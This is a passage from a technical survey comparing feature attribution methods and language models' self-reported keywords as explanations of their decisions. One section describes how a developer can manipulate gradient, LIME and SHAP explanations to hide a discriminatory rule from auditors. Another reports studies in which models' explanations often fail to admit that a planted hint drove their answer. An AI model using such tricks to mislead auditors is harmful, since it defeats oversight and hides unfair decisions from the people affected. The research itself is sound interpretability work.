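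The results come from one trained model per setting, and the paper did not test KernelSHAP. The results also favor methods that are good at finding a few decisive tokens. Ordinary reviews often contain redundant evidence, and saliency can miss important tokens in them, as it misses *superb* and *moving*. The paper recommends saliency for BERT when someone wants to know whether a simple combination of tokens determines the label, which is a narrower task than finding keywords for any decision.

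*TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) tests attribution methods on "mosaics", which join sentences of different classes so that it is known which sentence should support each class. For example, if "superb and moving" is joined to "a dull, slow mess", the words that support a positive verdict should come from the first sentence. The paper compared six attribution methods on three classification tasks and found Integrated Gradients the best overall in faithfulness and computing needs.

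This need not conflict with its weak results on BERT's planted tokens. A mosaic tests whether a method finds the right sentence, and a method can do that while ranking the wrong word first within it. The approach assumes that the model treats each sentence as evidence for its label, which is likely but not certain for a good classifier. It also suits methods with signed scores, because saliency scores are unsigned and cannot show which class a sentence supports.

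### Why the ranking changes

Early comparisons seemed to favor gradient methods. In 2020, Atanasova and colleagues ranked methods on three tasks and three architectures: BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network. A gradient method came first or second in all nine combinations. The overall score averaged five properties, including agreement with human annotators, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. Gradient methods also did best on faithfulness alone, which the study measured by masking words in order of their scores.

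The study did not include Integrated Gradients, and it estimated Shapley values with a sampling method other than KernelSHAP. With BERT on long film reviews, that method's overall score was 0.481, below the 0.517 for random scores. A small sampling budget may explain the low score.

**How each word's vector was reduced to one number** affected the ranking at least as much as the choice of method. For BERT on e-SNLI, Input×Gradient had an overall score of 0.796 with the L2 norm and 0.364 with the mean. The L2 norm is the length of the vector of products, so it has no sign. The mean ranks words the same way as the sum of the products, which is the standard Input×Gradient score. A reader who chose Input×Gradient because of this study and computed it the standard way would therefore be using one of the worst methods the study tested.

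Later results for the standard version agree. On the four classifiers in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, its token order was on average no better than a random one, as the first row of this table shows. The table gives percentages of tokens, and lower is better.

| Test | Saliency | Input×Gradient | Integrated Gradients | KernelSHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
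| Deleted before the decision changes, BERT family | 48 | 62 | 44 | 27 | 62 |
| Rewritten before the decision changes, fine-tuned Gemma | 34 | 41 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Rewritten before the decision changes, instruction-tuned Gemma | 41 | 43 | 45 | 44 | 45 |

The other two rows come from Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024). To avoid texts with missing words, they trained other language models as editors. An attribution method picks the top 10 percent of the tokens, and an editor replaces them with words meant to produce the opposite label. If the decision stays the same, the share rises in steps of 10 percentage points, up to half the text. The table gives averages over three editors for 200 short film reviews.

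As intended, the editing kept most texts from being off-distribution. For an instruction-tuned version of Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using saliency lists, 95 percent of the texts with mask tokens counted as off-distribution, compared with 1 to 8 percent of the edited texts. For a Gemma model fine-tuned on the task, almost no texts counted as off-distribution, regardless of how the words were replaced.

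The results also depend on **the model**. Saliency led the four methods by a wide margin on the fine-tuned Gemma, but its lead over random tokens shrank from 11 points to 3 on the instruction-tuned one. On long film reviews, Input×Gradient did best for the instruction-tuned model, and on news topics no method reliably beat random tokens. This is a reason for caution when using these methods to test self-explanations, because the chat models that write them are instruction-tuned.

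Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Noiser*, also found that the methods' ranking changes between language models. When the models continued short biographies, Integrated Gradients beat Input×Gradient on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 (4.11 to 2.60) but lost to it on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 (0.69 to 1.37). The scores are logarithms of the improvement over random attributions. Single-word deletion beat both methods on all six models. These results are weak evidence, because the study used soft measures without correcting for how many words each method keeps. On another task, eight of the study's ten methods have identical scores, to four decimal places, for two different sizes of Gemma 2, which looks like a copying error.

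A difference in computing budget probably explains much of KernelSHAP's fall from first place to the level of random tokens. The tests on the BERT family followed the default in SHAP's own software, which runs the model more than 2,000 times per text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used Captum, and if they kept its default of 25 runs, KernelSHAP had too few samples for most texts. They also ran Integrated Gradients with only five steps and a zero reference.

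For saliency, they took the gradient of the difference between the two labels' scores. For KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients, they instead computed attributions for each label, scaled each set to the same length, and subtracted one from the other, which can change the ranking. Single-word deletion, which had no such scaling, needed only 35 percent of the tokens on the fine-tuned model, almost as few as saliency. KernelSHAP's poor result is therefore unlikely to reflect a general failure of methods that remove words.

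The shortcut tests show the effect of the budget more directly. On BERT, LIME found 68 percent of the planted tokens with 100 altered texts and 83 percent with 3,000. Most of the improvement had come by 1,000 altered texts. Integrated Gradients gained little from using 1,000 steps instead of 100.

The measure and the data can also change how the methods rank. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) compared attribution methods while developing iFlip, a system that has a language model rewrite a text until a classifier changes its decision. The classifiers in the main experiments were BERT models. On long film reviews, SHAP had a comprehensiveness of 0.28 to 0.34, Input×Gradient 0.05 to 0.06, and AttnLRP 0.76 to 0.79. On news topics, SHAP scored 0.56 to 0.66 and beat AttnLRP in all three sets of results. On SNLI, all the methods scored close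 to zero. The results list the method only as SHAP, so they may not apply to KernelSHAP.

The same project shows that a list with high comprehensiveness may not be useful for another purpose. The rewriting model's success rate was only about 1 percent higher when it was given the highest-scoring words than when it was given the lowest-scoring ones, though it made 11 percent fewer edits. Wang and colleagues found that the model often rephrased whole sentences instead of changing the listed words. In Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's test, an editor could fill only the masked positions, so the result depended much more on the list.

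### Attributions inside the model

Several attribution methods may agree and still be wrong. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* tested this on GPT-2 Small with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into many features, each ideally with one meaning. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict a film review's sentiment from 116 of these features and computed each feature's attribution. They then changed the features one at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how much its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" shifted.

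SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient agreed fairly well with one another, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, but their correlations with the size of the measured effects were only 0.28, 0.28 and 0.20. None of their correlations with the direction of the effects differed significantly from zero. Part of the gap may come from the design, since the attributions explained the small network while the interventions tested GPT-2.

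The researchers also edited 100 pairs of sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added a clause expressing sentiment, SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79 percent of the time. When they deleted the only sentiment word, it did so 52 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. The researchers suggest that a deletion shifts many features slightly, so no single one stands out.

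These were internal features, and the SHAP algorithms were not KernelSHAP, so the figures do not apply to keyword lists. But the figures show why agreement among comparison methods cannot replace a test on the model.

### What attributions cannot reveal

Better settings cannot remove every error. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Bilodeau and colleagues proved that some attribution methods can be no better than guessing for answering certain questions about a model.

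Suppose a user sees the attributions for one input and has to answer a yes-or-no question about how the model behaves close to that input. One such question is whether slightly weakening *superb* would lower the score. Sensitivity is the chance of a correct answer when the truth is yes, and specificity is the chance when the truth is no, both for the least favorable model. The theorem gives

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

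Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "yes" gives 1 + 0, so the attributions are no help. The result has these conditions:

- The method satisfies completeness.
- It is also linear, so if one model's output is the sum of two others' outputs, its attributions are the sum of theirs. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values meet both conditions.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave differently near the input but compensate elsewhere. Neural networks easily satisfy this.
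- The question concerns behavior in a small region around the input, while the attributions also depend on what happens further away.

This can happen with the film review model. If we replace its term for praise, 0.6(s + m − s·m), with 0.3s + 0.3m, the full review still scores 0.8. Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP also give every word the same attribution as before, including 0.3 for *superb*, so nobody could tell from these attributions which model produced them. But slightly weakening *superb* now lowers the score, and masking it lowers the score by 0.3. Neither change lowered the score in the original model.

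The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show that the methods usually fail on trained models. It also does not cover saliency and Input×Gradient, which are not complete. Their scores differ between the two film review models, because the gradient for *superb* is 0 in one and 0.3 in the other.

Bilodeau and colleagues also suggest a remedy, which is to define the question and run the model to answer it. To find out what happens without *superb*, a researcher can mask it and look at the score. This is easy for single words, but testing every list soon takes many runs, since a 20-word text has 190 pairs of words and 15,504 lists of five. Attributions are still useful for choosing which lists to try.

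For keyword tests, the theorem therefore limits how researchers should interpret the scores more than whether they can use the lists. They cannot tell from a score of 0.3 what deleting the word would do, but a list made from such scores can still be a good comparison if deleting its words changes the output a lot.

### When the developer manipulates the scores

So far, the errors have been accidental. Someone who trains a model can also cause them on purpose.

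Gradients are vulnerable because they depend on inputs between real texts. Anders and colleagues proved in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) that a developer can change a classifier's gradient-based explanations almost at will without changing its behavior on realistic data. For the film review model, one extra term is enough:

3·s·(1 − s)·b

where b is 1 if *but* is present. The term is zero whenever *superb* is either fully present or fully masked, so every possible review keeps its score. Yet Integrated Gradients now gives *but* 0.5, the highest score of all, and lowers *superb* from 0.3 to −0.2. The scores still add up to 0.8, so the convergence check finds nothing wrong. Input×Gradient gives *superb* −3, as if it were strong criticism.

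This term doesn't affect KernelSHAP, because KernelSHAP only keeps or masks whole words, but a developer can exploit the masking instead. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that discriminated by race on real records but switched to a harmless rule when a record looked artificially altered. LIME and SHAP tested these classifiers mostly on altered records, so their explanations often reflected the harmless rule and hid the discrimination.

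A film review model could do the same by scoring complete reviews with its normal formula and giving any review with a gap 0.8 if it contains *but* and 0 if it doesn't. KernelSHAP would then assign the whole 0.8 to *but* and 0 to every other word. A deletion test with the same masks would confirm this false explanation, because masking *but* would lower the score by 0.8 and masking the praise would change nothing. Replacing words with other natural words, as Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh did, could expose the trick because the text would have no gaps.

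This kind of manipulation takes deliberate effort, so it is a minor concern for most research on open models. It matters more when a company uses attributions to convince an auditor that its model makes fair decisions.

### Choosing a comparison method

No method is best on every model, so it makes sense to compare a model's keywords with the results of more than one method. On an open model, KernelSHAP with enough samples, saliency and single-word deletion work well together because they fail in different ways. Of these, only KernelSHAP and single-word deletion can be used on a closed model. If the researchers can fine-tune a copy of the model, a small test with planted tokens can show which settings work for that architecture before the main experiment.

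| | Saliency maps | Input×Gradient | Integrated Gradients | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Weights | Weights | Weights | Outputs only |
| Cost per text | One forward and one backward pass | One forward and one backward pass | Usually 20 to 300 forward and backward passes | Hundreds to thousands of forward passes |
| Sign | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Completeness | No | No | Yes, with enough steps | Yes, even with too few samples |
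| Main failure | Misses redundant words and mixes support with opposition | Misses redundant words and often ranks poorly on BERT-type models | Changes with the reference input | Changes from run to run with a small budget, and depends on the mask |
| When to use it | To find a few decisive words in a BERT-type classifier, or to process many texts cheaply | When a quick estimate needs a sign, preferably with the AttnLRP changes | When the model has a natural reference, such as a trained mask token | For closed models, and for lists of words that act together |

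## Measuring overlap between keywords and attributions

In deletion tests, researchers compare the model's keywords with an attribution method's list to see which does better. They also use attributions as a standard that the keywords should match, counting the words the two lists share and treating a large overlap as a sign of faithfulness. Huang et al., Randl et al. and Brandl et al. all made such comparisons for keywords that language models wrote. Once the attributions exist, comparing the lists takes no further model runs. But attribution methods often produce different lists for the same decision, so the result depends on which method is used.

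### The measures

Three measures compare two lists, here with k words each:

- **Top-k agreement** = shared words / k
- **Intersection over union** = shared words / words in at least one list
- **Cohen's kappa** = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For kappa, two lists agree on a word if both include it or both leave it out. Chance agreement is the average agreement between unrelated lists of the same lengths.

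Suppose again that the model named *superb* and *dull* for the film review. Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP give *superb* and *moving*, while saliency and Input×Gradient give *not* and *dull*. The model's list shares one word with each pair, so it gets the same scores against all four methods.

| Measure | The model's list | Average random pair |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k agreement | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Intersection over union | 0.33 | 0.3 |
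| Cohen's kappa | 0.17 | 0 |

The random pairs come from the five words that affect the score, and the model's list barely beats them.

For lists of equal length, kappa equals (a − k/M) / (1 − k/M), where a is the top-k agreement and M is the number of words in the text. This correction matters when texts differ in length. If two lists of ten words share five, kappa is 0 for a 20-word text and 0.47 for a 200-word text. Kappa also depends on which words count as candidates. Counting *but* as a candidate in the film review raises kappa from 0.17 to 0.25, although the lists stay the same.

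Spearman's rank correlation compares whole rankings. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the words' ranks in two orderings, and without ties it equals

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [M(M² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a word's two ranks. It ranges from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. A plain keyword list has no order, so rank correlation is more useful for comparing two sets of scores.

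Rank correlation counts the bottom of the ranking as much as the top. Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient share no top-two word on the film review, yet their rank correlation is 0.16 because both rank *slow* last. Without *slow*, the correlation would be −0.78.

### The disagreement problem

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who used attribution methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The paper also compares six methods, including the four discussed here, on tables, text and images.

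The text experiment used a recurrent network that sorts news by topic and compared each method's top 11 words, a quarter of the average text. Saliency and Input×Gradient shared 61 percent of these words, while chance would give about 25 percent. KernelSHAP's rank correlations with the other methods were lower, at about 0.2 to 0.4. Too little sampling probably doesn't explain this, because the number of samples was either increased until the results settled or set far higher than earlier work recommended.

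Rank agreement, one of the measures Krishna and colleagues use, makes the disagreement between methods look worse than it is. It counts a shared word only if the word has the same position in both lists, and it was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. They describe this as disagreement on more than 90 percent of the top words, but two methods could select the same 11 words and still score zero if every word had a different position in each list. An unordered keyword list has no positions to compare, so only the shared words matter.

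The data scientists had no good way to choose between conflicting explanations. In a second study, 86 percent of responses showed that people either used arbitrary rules, such as picking a favorite method, or did not know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanations a goal of training the model. That may help someone building a new model, but it cannot show which method was right about an existing one.

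Low overlap with one method therefore does not prove that a keyword list is unfaithful. If the model had named *not* and *dull*, its list would match Input×Gradient exactly and share no words with KernelSHAP, even though both methods compute their scores correctly.

Averaging the overlap over several methods doesn't solve the problem. The list *superb*, *dull* has an agreement of 0.5 with each of the four methods, while the average agreement between pairs of methods is only 0.33. The list scores higher because it contains one word from each group of methods, but masking both words doesn't change the decision.

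High overlap can also mislead, because both lists may contain the obvious words. Most readers would pick *superb* and *moving* as the reasons for a positive verdict without knowing anything about the model. If the model lists them and KernelSHAP also ranks them highly, the list is probably right for this review. But the match is weak evidence that the model would list the right words when its decision depends on something unexpected.

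A useful control is to measure how well human-marked words, or another model's keywords, match the same attributions. Texts with surprising attributions are also more informative. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues studied a classifier that used "Posting" to recognize messages about atheism. A self-explanation that named this word would be much stronger evidence of faithfulness than one that named "God".

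### Comparing what drives the answer and the explanation

Explanations in full sentences may not name particular input words, so there is no list to compare. CC-SHAP, which Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, introduced, compares the input words that drive the answer with those that drive the explanation:

1. Estimate the Shapley value of every input token for the model's answer.
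2. Divide each value by the sum of all the absolute values, which gives each token's share.
3. Do the same for every token of the explanation, and average the shares.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity between the two sets of shares. It is 1 if they are in the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

For the film review, the answer's shares are 0.25 each for *superb* and *moving*, 0.17 each for *not* and *dull*, and −0.17 for *slow*. CC-SHAP would be 0.65 if the explanation depended equally on *superb* and *dull* and on nothing else, and 0.77 if it depended equally on *superb* and *moving* instead.

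CC-SHAP is based on the idea that a faithful explanation should draw on the same input as the answer. Unlike many other tests, it does not need someone to write altered inputs or judge whether an explanation mentions an alteration. It also gives a graded score for each example. However, computing Shapley values involves masking tokens, so the model still has to process texts with gaps.

Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 open models on five tasks, with 100 examples per task. On the three tasks they present in most detail, average scores for explanations written after the answer were low, ranging from −0.19 to 0.25. On all three tasks, the chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral scored higher than the versions without chat training.

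Some of these low scores may be due to sampling noise. The researchers used only about two masked inputs per token, or 101 for a 50-token text, far below the default in SHAP's KernelSHAP function. Random errors in the shares tend to move the similarity closer to zero. Repeated runs gave similar averages, but that does not rule out sampling noise as a cause, since noise would lower the average in every run. Using more samples would take longer, and CC-SHAP already took about four minutes per example.

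Parcalabescu and Frank say that CC-SHAP measures self-consistency, not faithfulness. A model can use the same words for its answer and its explanation but process them differently. In the film review, *dull* supports the positive decision because *not* comes before it. An explanation that called the film dull would also depend on *dull*, so it could score well despite being wrong.

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested CC-SHAP on pairs of explanations designed so that only one was faithful. For example, they could tell one copy of a model that Rihanna is a researcher and another that she is a lawyer. Both copies should then deny that she is a singer, but for different reasons, so an explanation that calls her a researcher is faithful only to the first copy. A good measure should give the faithful explanation the higher score, which guessing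 would do half the time.

For explanations written after the answer, CC-SHAP favored the faithful one in 47 to 56 percent of pairs in six of eight combinations of model and task. In the other two, both on analogies, it did so in 35 percent of pairs for one model and 90 percent for the other. These two results are hard to interpret because planting the facts often seemed to fail on that task. The test is also a poor match for keyword lists, because the explanations differed in the facts they cited, not in which words of the question they relied on.

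Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) raise a broader objection in *NeuroFaith*, arguing that agreement between attributions can show that the same parts of a computation contributed to the answer and the explanation, but does not account for what the model's internal representations mean. One of their example questions is which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from. The answer is Sweden, and the intermediate step is Ingmar Bergman, whose name is not in the question. An explanation that named another Swedish director could depend on the same input words and still be false.

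The NeuroFaith method therefore looks in the model's internal activity for the director named in its explanation. When the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 answered such two-step questions correctly, the intermediate step given in its explanation was detectable in 69 percent of cases. In this experiment, detection shows that the model represented the name, but not that its answer depended on it.

The objection matters less for keywords than for full explanations, because a keyword list identifies input words that mattered without describing the steps between them and the answer. But a list that contains *dull* does not show whether the model treated the word as praise or criticism.

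### Training models to match attributions

If attributions are a good standard, researchers can train models to write explanations that match them. But a model trained to agree with an attribution method will probably score better by that method whether or not its explanations have become more faithful, so using the score as evidence of faithfulness risks being circular.

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, used an approach similar to CC-SHAP but with LIME or a version of Integrated Gradients, which need less compute. For each multiple-choice question, they sampled five explanations and computed the rank correlation between the attributions for the answer and those for each explanation. They then trained the model to prefer the explanation with the highest correlation over the one with the lowest.

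The gains in correlation were modest, and accuracy changed little. With LIME, the average correlation for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 rose from 0.18 to 0.21 on commonsense questions. On a set of easy science questions, the average for the worst of the five explanations rose from −0.02 to 0.02, which the paper reports as a 92.6 percent improvement. Training only on the best explanations, without the rejected ones, made the correlation worse.

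The improvement carried over to new question sets but mostly not to other attribution methods. Models trained with Integrated Gradients showed no reliable gain when measured with LIME, and vice versa. When the two methods ranked the same five explanations, their top choices matched about 20 percent of the time and their top threes overlapped by about 60 percent. Two random rankings of five explanations would agree equally often, although Admoni and colleagues call this level of agreement moderate.

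They argue that the training did not exploit quirks of one method, because cosine similarity also improved even though they trained only on rank correlation. But both measures compare the same attributions, so the improvement in cosine similarity is not independent evidence. People found the explanations about as plausible as before, though plausibility does not measure faithfulness. The results show that explanations can be trained to agree better with a chosen attribution method, but not that the explanations became more faithful.

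Doi and colleagues did test their trained models by removing words. They trained two models to name the keywords that they had computed by masking one word at a time. These are the flip rates on new texts before and after training, in percent:

| Task | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of short messages | 12.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 19.9 | 45.7 | 17.7 | 29.9 |
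| News topics | 24.8 | 19.9 | 18.5 | 28.1 |

Training on the correct labels instead brought little or no improvement, so practice at the tasks does not explain the gains. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on sentiment keywords also improved by 7.2 and 4.4 points on the two tasks it had not trained on.

This evidence is still partly circular because masking was used both to produce the training keywords and to test the results. In a more independent test, models had to rewrite a message so that their decision would change. Models trained only to name keywords also got better at this on sentiment. However, replacing "hate" with "love" will change almost any sentiment classifier's decision, so a model can pass with little information about how it makes its own decisions. Training a model on another model's computed keywords would show whether the improvement depends on information about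 the trained model's own decisions.

Training also changed the models' decisions. The larger model's accuracy on news topics fell from 82 to 60 percent after training on keywords, according to Doi and colleagues' figures, although they reported no significant loss of accuracy. Removing any word, not just a keyword, may have become more likely to change the model's decision. Comparing flip rates for random words before and after training would show how much of the improvement comes from this.

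Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026), in *Faithfulness Serum*, provide the most independent evidence of the three. Their method leaves the model's weights unchanged. It scores each token of the question with a refinement of AttnLRP, then steers the model toward high-scoring tokens while it writes the explanation. In three of the model's layers, the steered attention to a token is

A + αR

where A is the original attention, R is the token's attribution score and α sets the strength. If α is too high, the text becomes repetitive.

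The researchers tested the explanations by adding hints to questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor had indicated answer C. For each type of hint, they kept 1,000 questions on which the model switched to the suggested answer, so the hint was a known cause of the decision. A second language model then checked each explanation for an acknowledgment that the first model had relied on the hint.

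With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, steering increased the share of explanations that did so from 36 to 48 percent for suggestions from a person such as the professor, and from 9 to 16 percent for hints that said the answer came from unauthorized access. Using attention weights instead of the AttnLRP-type scores gave smaller gains, which suggests that the quality of the attributions matters.

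A better question helped even more in the second case. When Alon and colleagues asked the model to list any external hints separately, the share reached 48 percent without steering and 62 percent with it. But the hint had changed the answer to every test question. Running the same test on questions where the hint made no difference would show whether steering also leads models to attribute their answers to hints they ignored.

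## What studies of models' own keywords have found

Several studies have tested whether the words a language model gives as its reasons are faithful. The earliest ones, which used short texts and fairly weak comparison methods, found models' own explanations about as faithful as computed ones. Studies with stronger comparison methods have mostly found models' own explanations less faithful. None of the studies below ran all four attribution methods against keywords the model named, so the evidence on those methods is incomplete.

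### Early results with no clear winner

In 2023, Huang and colleagues had ChatGPT classify 100 short film reviews and score every word, either before or after the decision. Their comparison methods were LIME and single-word deletion, both based on the confidence that ChatGPT stated with each answer. These are the results when ChatGPT decided first:

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency gap | Flip rate, top word only | Smallest flipping share |
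|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's own scores | 0.27 | 0.22 | 7% | 56% |
| LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 | 10% | 56% |
| Single-word deletion | 0.20 | 0.23 | 14% | 64% |

Single-word deletion did best on the flip rate, where it has an advantage because it chooses its top word by nearly the same test. ChatGPT's scores and LIME performed almost equally on the other measures. Huang and colleagues concluded that no method was clearly best and that ChatGPT's scores could be a substitute for LIME that takes little computation. ChatGPT gave its scores with its answer, while LIME needed an average of 183 altered reviews and about 20 minutes per explanation.

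ChatGPT scored every word in those tests, but in a separate run it named only the most important ones, as it tends to do in ordinary conversations. When it made its prediction before choosing keywords, the keywords had a comprehensiveness of 0.11, against 0.18 for equally long lists from LIME. The two kinds of list did about equally well on the other measures, with sufficiency gaps of 0.25 and 0.26 and a flip rate of 31 percent each. The evidence that ChatGPT's explanations are as faithful as LIME's is therefore weaker for keywords than for full scores.

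The wording of the prompt may have made the keywords worse. The researchers asked ChatGPT for the words that mattered most to the review's "overall positivity level", ordered from most to least positive. For a negative review, ChatGPT could have followed this by listing words of praise, and deleting those would only make the review more negative. The study also had no random lists for comparison, so it is unclear whether 0.11 is better than chance.

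ChatGPT's scores, LIME and single-word deletion agreed poorly about which words mattered. Huang and colleagues suggest that all three may have missed a much better list, or that the measures may have been too coarse to separate good lists from bad ones. ChatGPT's rounded confidence values support the second explanation. When ChatGPT decided before scoring the words, deleting a single word left its confidence unchanged for 54.5 percent of words. Deleting the top-ranked word flipped at most 14 percent of decisions, compared with about 25 percent in earlier tests of a fine-tuned RoBERTa model.

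### Signs that models copy human judgment

Another experiment by Huang and colleagues suggests that ChatGPT may copy such scores from examples rather than describe how it used each word. They showed it three reviews with word scores they had chosen by intuition, then asked it to score a new review. One of the examples gave *great* a score of 0.825, and ChatGPT gave *great* the same score in the new review.

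Randl and colleagues came to suspect something similar in 2024. They tested two versions of Google's Gemma and one of Llama 3, with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Because these models are open, the researchers could apply Input×Gradient and two other gradient-based methods. The models classified 200 food recall titles by type of hazard, such as biological contamination or allergens, and 200 short film review excerpts by sentiment. They then had to name the words or phrases that had most influenced each decision.

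The keywords correlated positively with Input×Gradient for all three models on food recalls, but showed no correlation on film reviews. This is probably because a recall title usually has one or two decisive words, such as *salmonella*, which any reasonable method should find, while the evidence in a film review is scattered over the whole excerpt. Randl and colleagues conclude that the keywords and the attributions were not directly related, and that on recalls both simply matched the obvious words.

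The computed lists had no general advantage in deletion tests. On food recalls, the most faithful lists included the models' keywords, the words marked by human experts, and the words chosen by one of the gradient-based methods. On film reviews, human-marked words did better than the keywords of the two larger models. The people who marked these words had not seen the models' decisions. Randl and colleagues therefore argue that self-explanations are faithful because they imitate human judgment.

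Their results fit another explanation equally well. A model that classifies recalls as people do will rely on *salmonella*. It may name that word because people would, or because it has some information about its own decision. Only texts that the model classifies for a surprising reason, such as a planted shortcut, could show which explanation is right. Randl and colleagues found the same gap between plausible and faithful keywords in their 2025 extension to larger models and a third task.

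Randl and colleagues may also have underrated the computed lists in their 2024 study. They rule out saturation for the two larger models because the largest gradients in each text were well above zero. But a large gradient for one word does not rule out saturation at another, as *not* and *superb* show in the invented film review.

The masks caused another problem. When every word of a food recall was hidden, the smallest Gemma always answered "biological", so it could never change its decision on the 30 percent of texts it had originally put in that class. Llama 3 replied in 83 percent of cases that the text was missing, which differs from the original answer no matter which words the explanation had listed.

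In *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification*, an early version of the systematic comparison mentioned earlier, Brandl and Eberle (2024) also compared models' own keywords with words marked by people and with attributions. They computed the attributions using layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the model's layers to give each input token a share. The models' keywords were about as faithful as the attributions, but matched the words people had marked far better than the attributions did.

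Weaknesses in both kinds of list complicate this result. When the request set no limit, models named about 80 percent of the words in a text. Deleting that many words leaves almost nothing to classify, so a changed classification is weak evidence that the words were well chosen. The top attributions often fell on the instructions instead of the text. Those tokens cannot match anything that people marked, so part of the gap in agreement may come from which tokens each method could choose.

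Mehrazar and colleagues compared the five keywords that GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo, DeepSeek-V3 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 gave for the emotion in Persian texts. When two models chose the same emotion for a text, they shared more than half of their keywords. The overlap between models and people was consistently lower, which suggests that the models do not copy people closely. Mehrazar and colleagues think that the models share statistical habits from training, whereas people pay more attention to colloquial and emotional cues. But one person chose the human keywords for each text and others only checked them, so the study does not show how well two people would have agreed.

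When the models decided first, masking the five keywords flipped between 30 percent (Llama) and 53 percent (GPT-4-turbo) of their decisions. The figure for human readers was also 53 percent, but it is not a useful standard because different people classified the full and masked versions of each text. People matched the dataset's label on only 66 percent of full texts, so many of their flips may be ordinary disagreement. It would be better to mask the human keywords in the models' input and count how often the models change their decisions.

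Mehrazar and colleagues conclude that keywords are more faithful when a model decides first and explains afterwards. The sufficiency gap supports this for all four models. For GPT-4o, it was 0.08 when the model decided first and 0.25 when it explained first. Comprehensiveness supports the opposite conclusion for every model except GPT-4o. The study used no random lists or attribution methods, so its results can be used to compare models and prompts, but not to determine how far the keywords fall short of a good list.

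Madsen and colleagues, who designed the self-consistency check, also left out attribution methods and human-marked words. They tested Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral and found that faithfulness depended on the model, the task and the kind of explanation. On sentiment, lists of important words were the most faithful explanations for Mistral, but for Llama 2, explanations in which the model rewrote the text to change its decision were more faithful. A result for one model is therefore weak evidence about another, even on the same task.

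### Comparisons with stronger methods

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested self-explanations of summaries instead of classifications. DeepSeek-V3 and the 8-billion-parameter Granite 3.3 summarized news articles from two collections, XSUM and CNN/DM, then ranked numbered units of each article (sentences and phrases) by their importance to the summary. The comparison methods were deleting one unit at a time and the variants of LIME and SHAP that the researchers had adapted for long texts. For each ranking, they removed the top units, up to 20 percent of the article, and measured how far the output moved from the original summary. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, where higher is better.

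| Model and data | Target score | Model's own ranking | Single-unit deletion | LIME variant | SHAP variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite, XSUM | Probability | 9.5 | 18.9 | 18.9 | 19.0 |
| Granite, XSUM | Text comparison | 12.4 | 14.2 | 15.4 | 14.4 |
| Granite, CNN/DM | Probability | 7.1 | 16.9 | 17.3 | 17.4 |
| Granite, CNN/DM | Text comparison | 8.9 | 11.0 | 11.9 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeek, XSUM | Text comparison | 10.5 | 12.3 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
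| DeepSeek, CNN/DM | Text comparison | 13.5 | 13.5 | 14.1 | 14.0 |

The LIME and SHAP variants beat the model's own ranking in every row. The computed rankings had an advantage because they were judged by the same target score used to produce them. This advantage probably does not explain the whole gap for Granite, where the computed rankings scored about twice as high as the model's own when the target was a probability. The gap nearly disappeared for DeepSeek on CNN/DM, where the model's own ranking tied with single-unit deletion. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also cite Fragkathoulas and Chlapanis, who earlier found that self-explanations identified keywords for question answering less faithfully than numerical attributions did.

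Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, found a wider gap on a different kind of task, deciding whether two records, such as product listings from two shops, describe the same thing. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 did this on ten datasets and scored either every field of the records, such as the price, or every word. The comparison methods were Lemon, a relative of LIME, and CERTA, which copies in values from other records and counts how often changing a field coincides with a change of decision.

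The researchers removed the top-scoring 10 to 90 percent of fields or words and measured how well the model still identified matching records. They report the area under the resulting curve, where lower is better. Averaged over the datasets, self-explanations scored between 0.13 and 0.32, depending on the model, the prompt and whether the explanation scored fields or words. Lemon scored 0.06 to 0.09 and CERTA 0.03 to 0.04, both significantly better than the self-explanations in every comparison.

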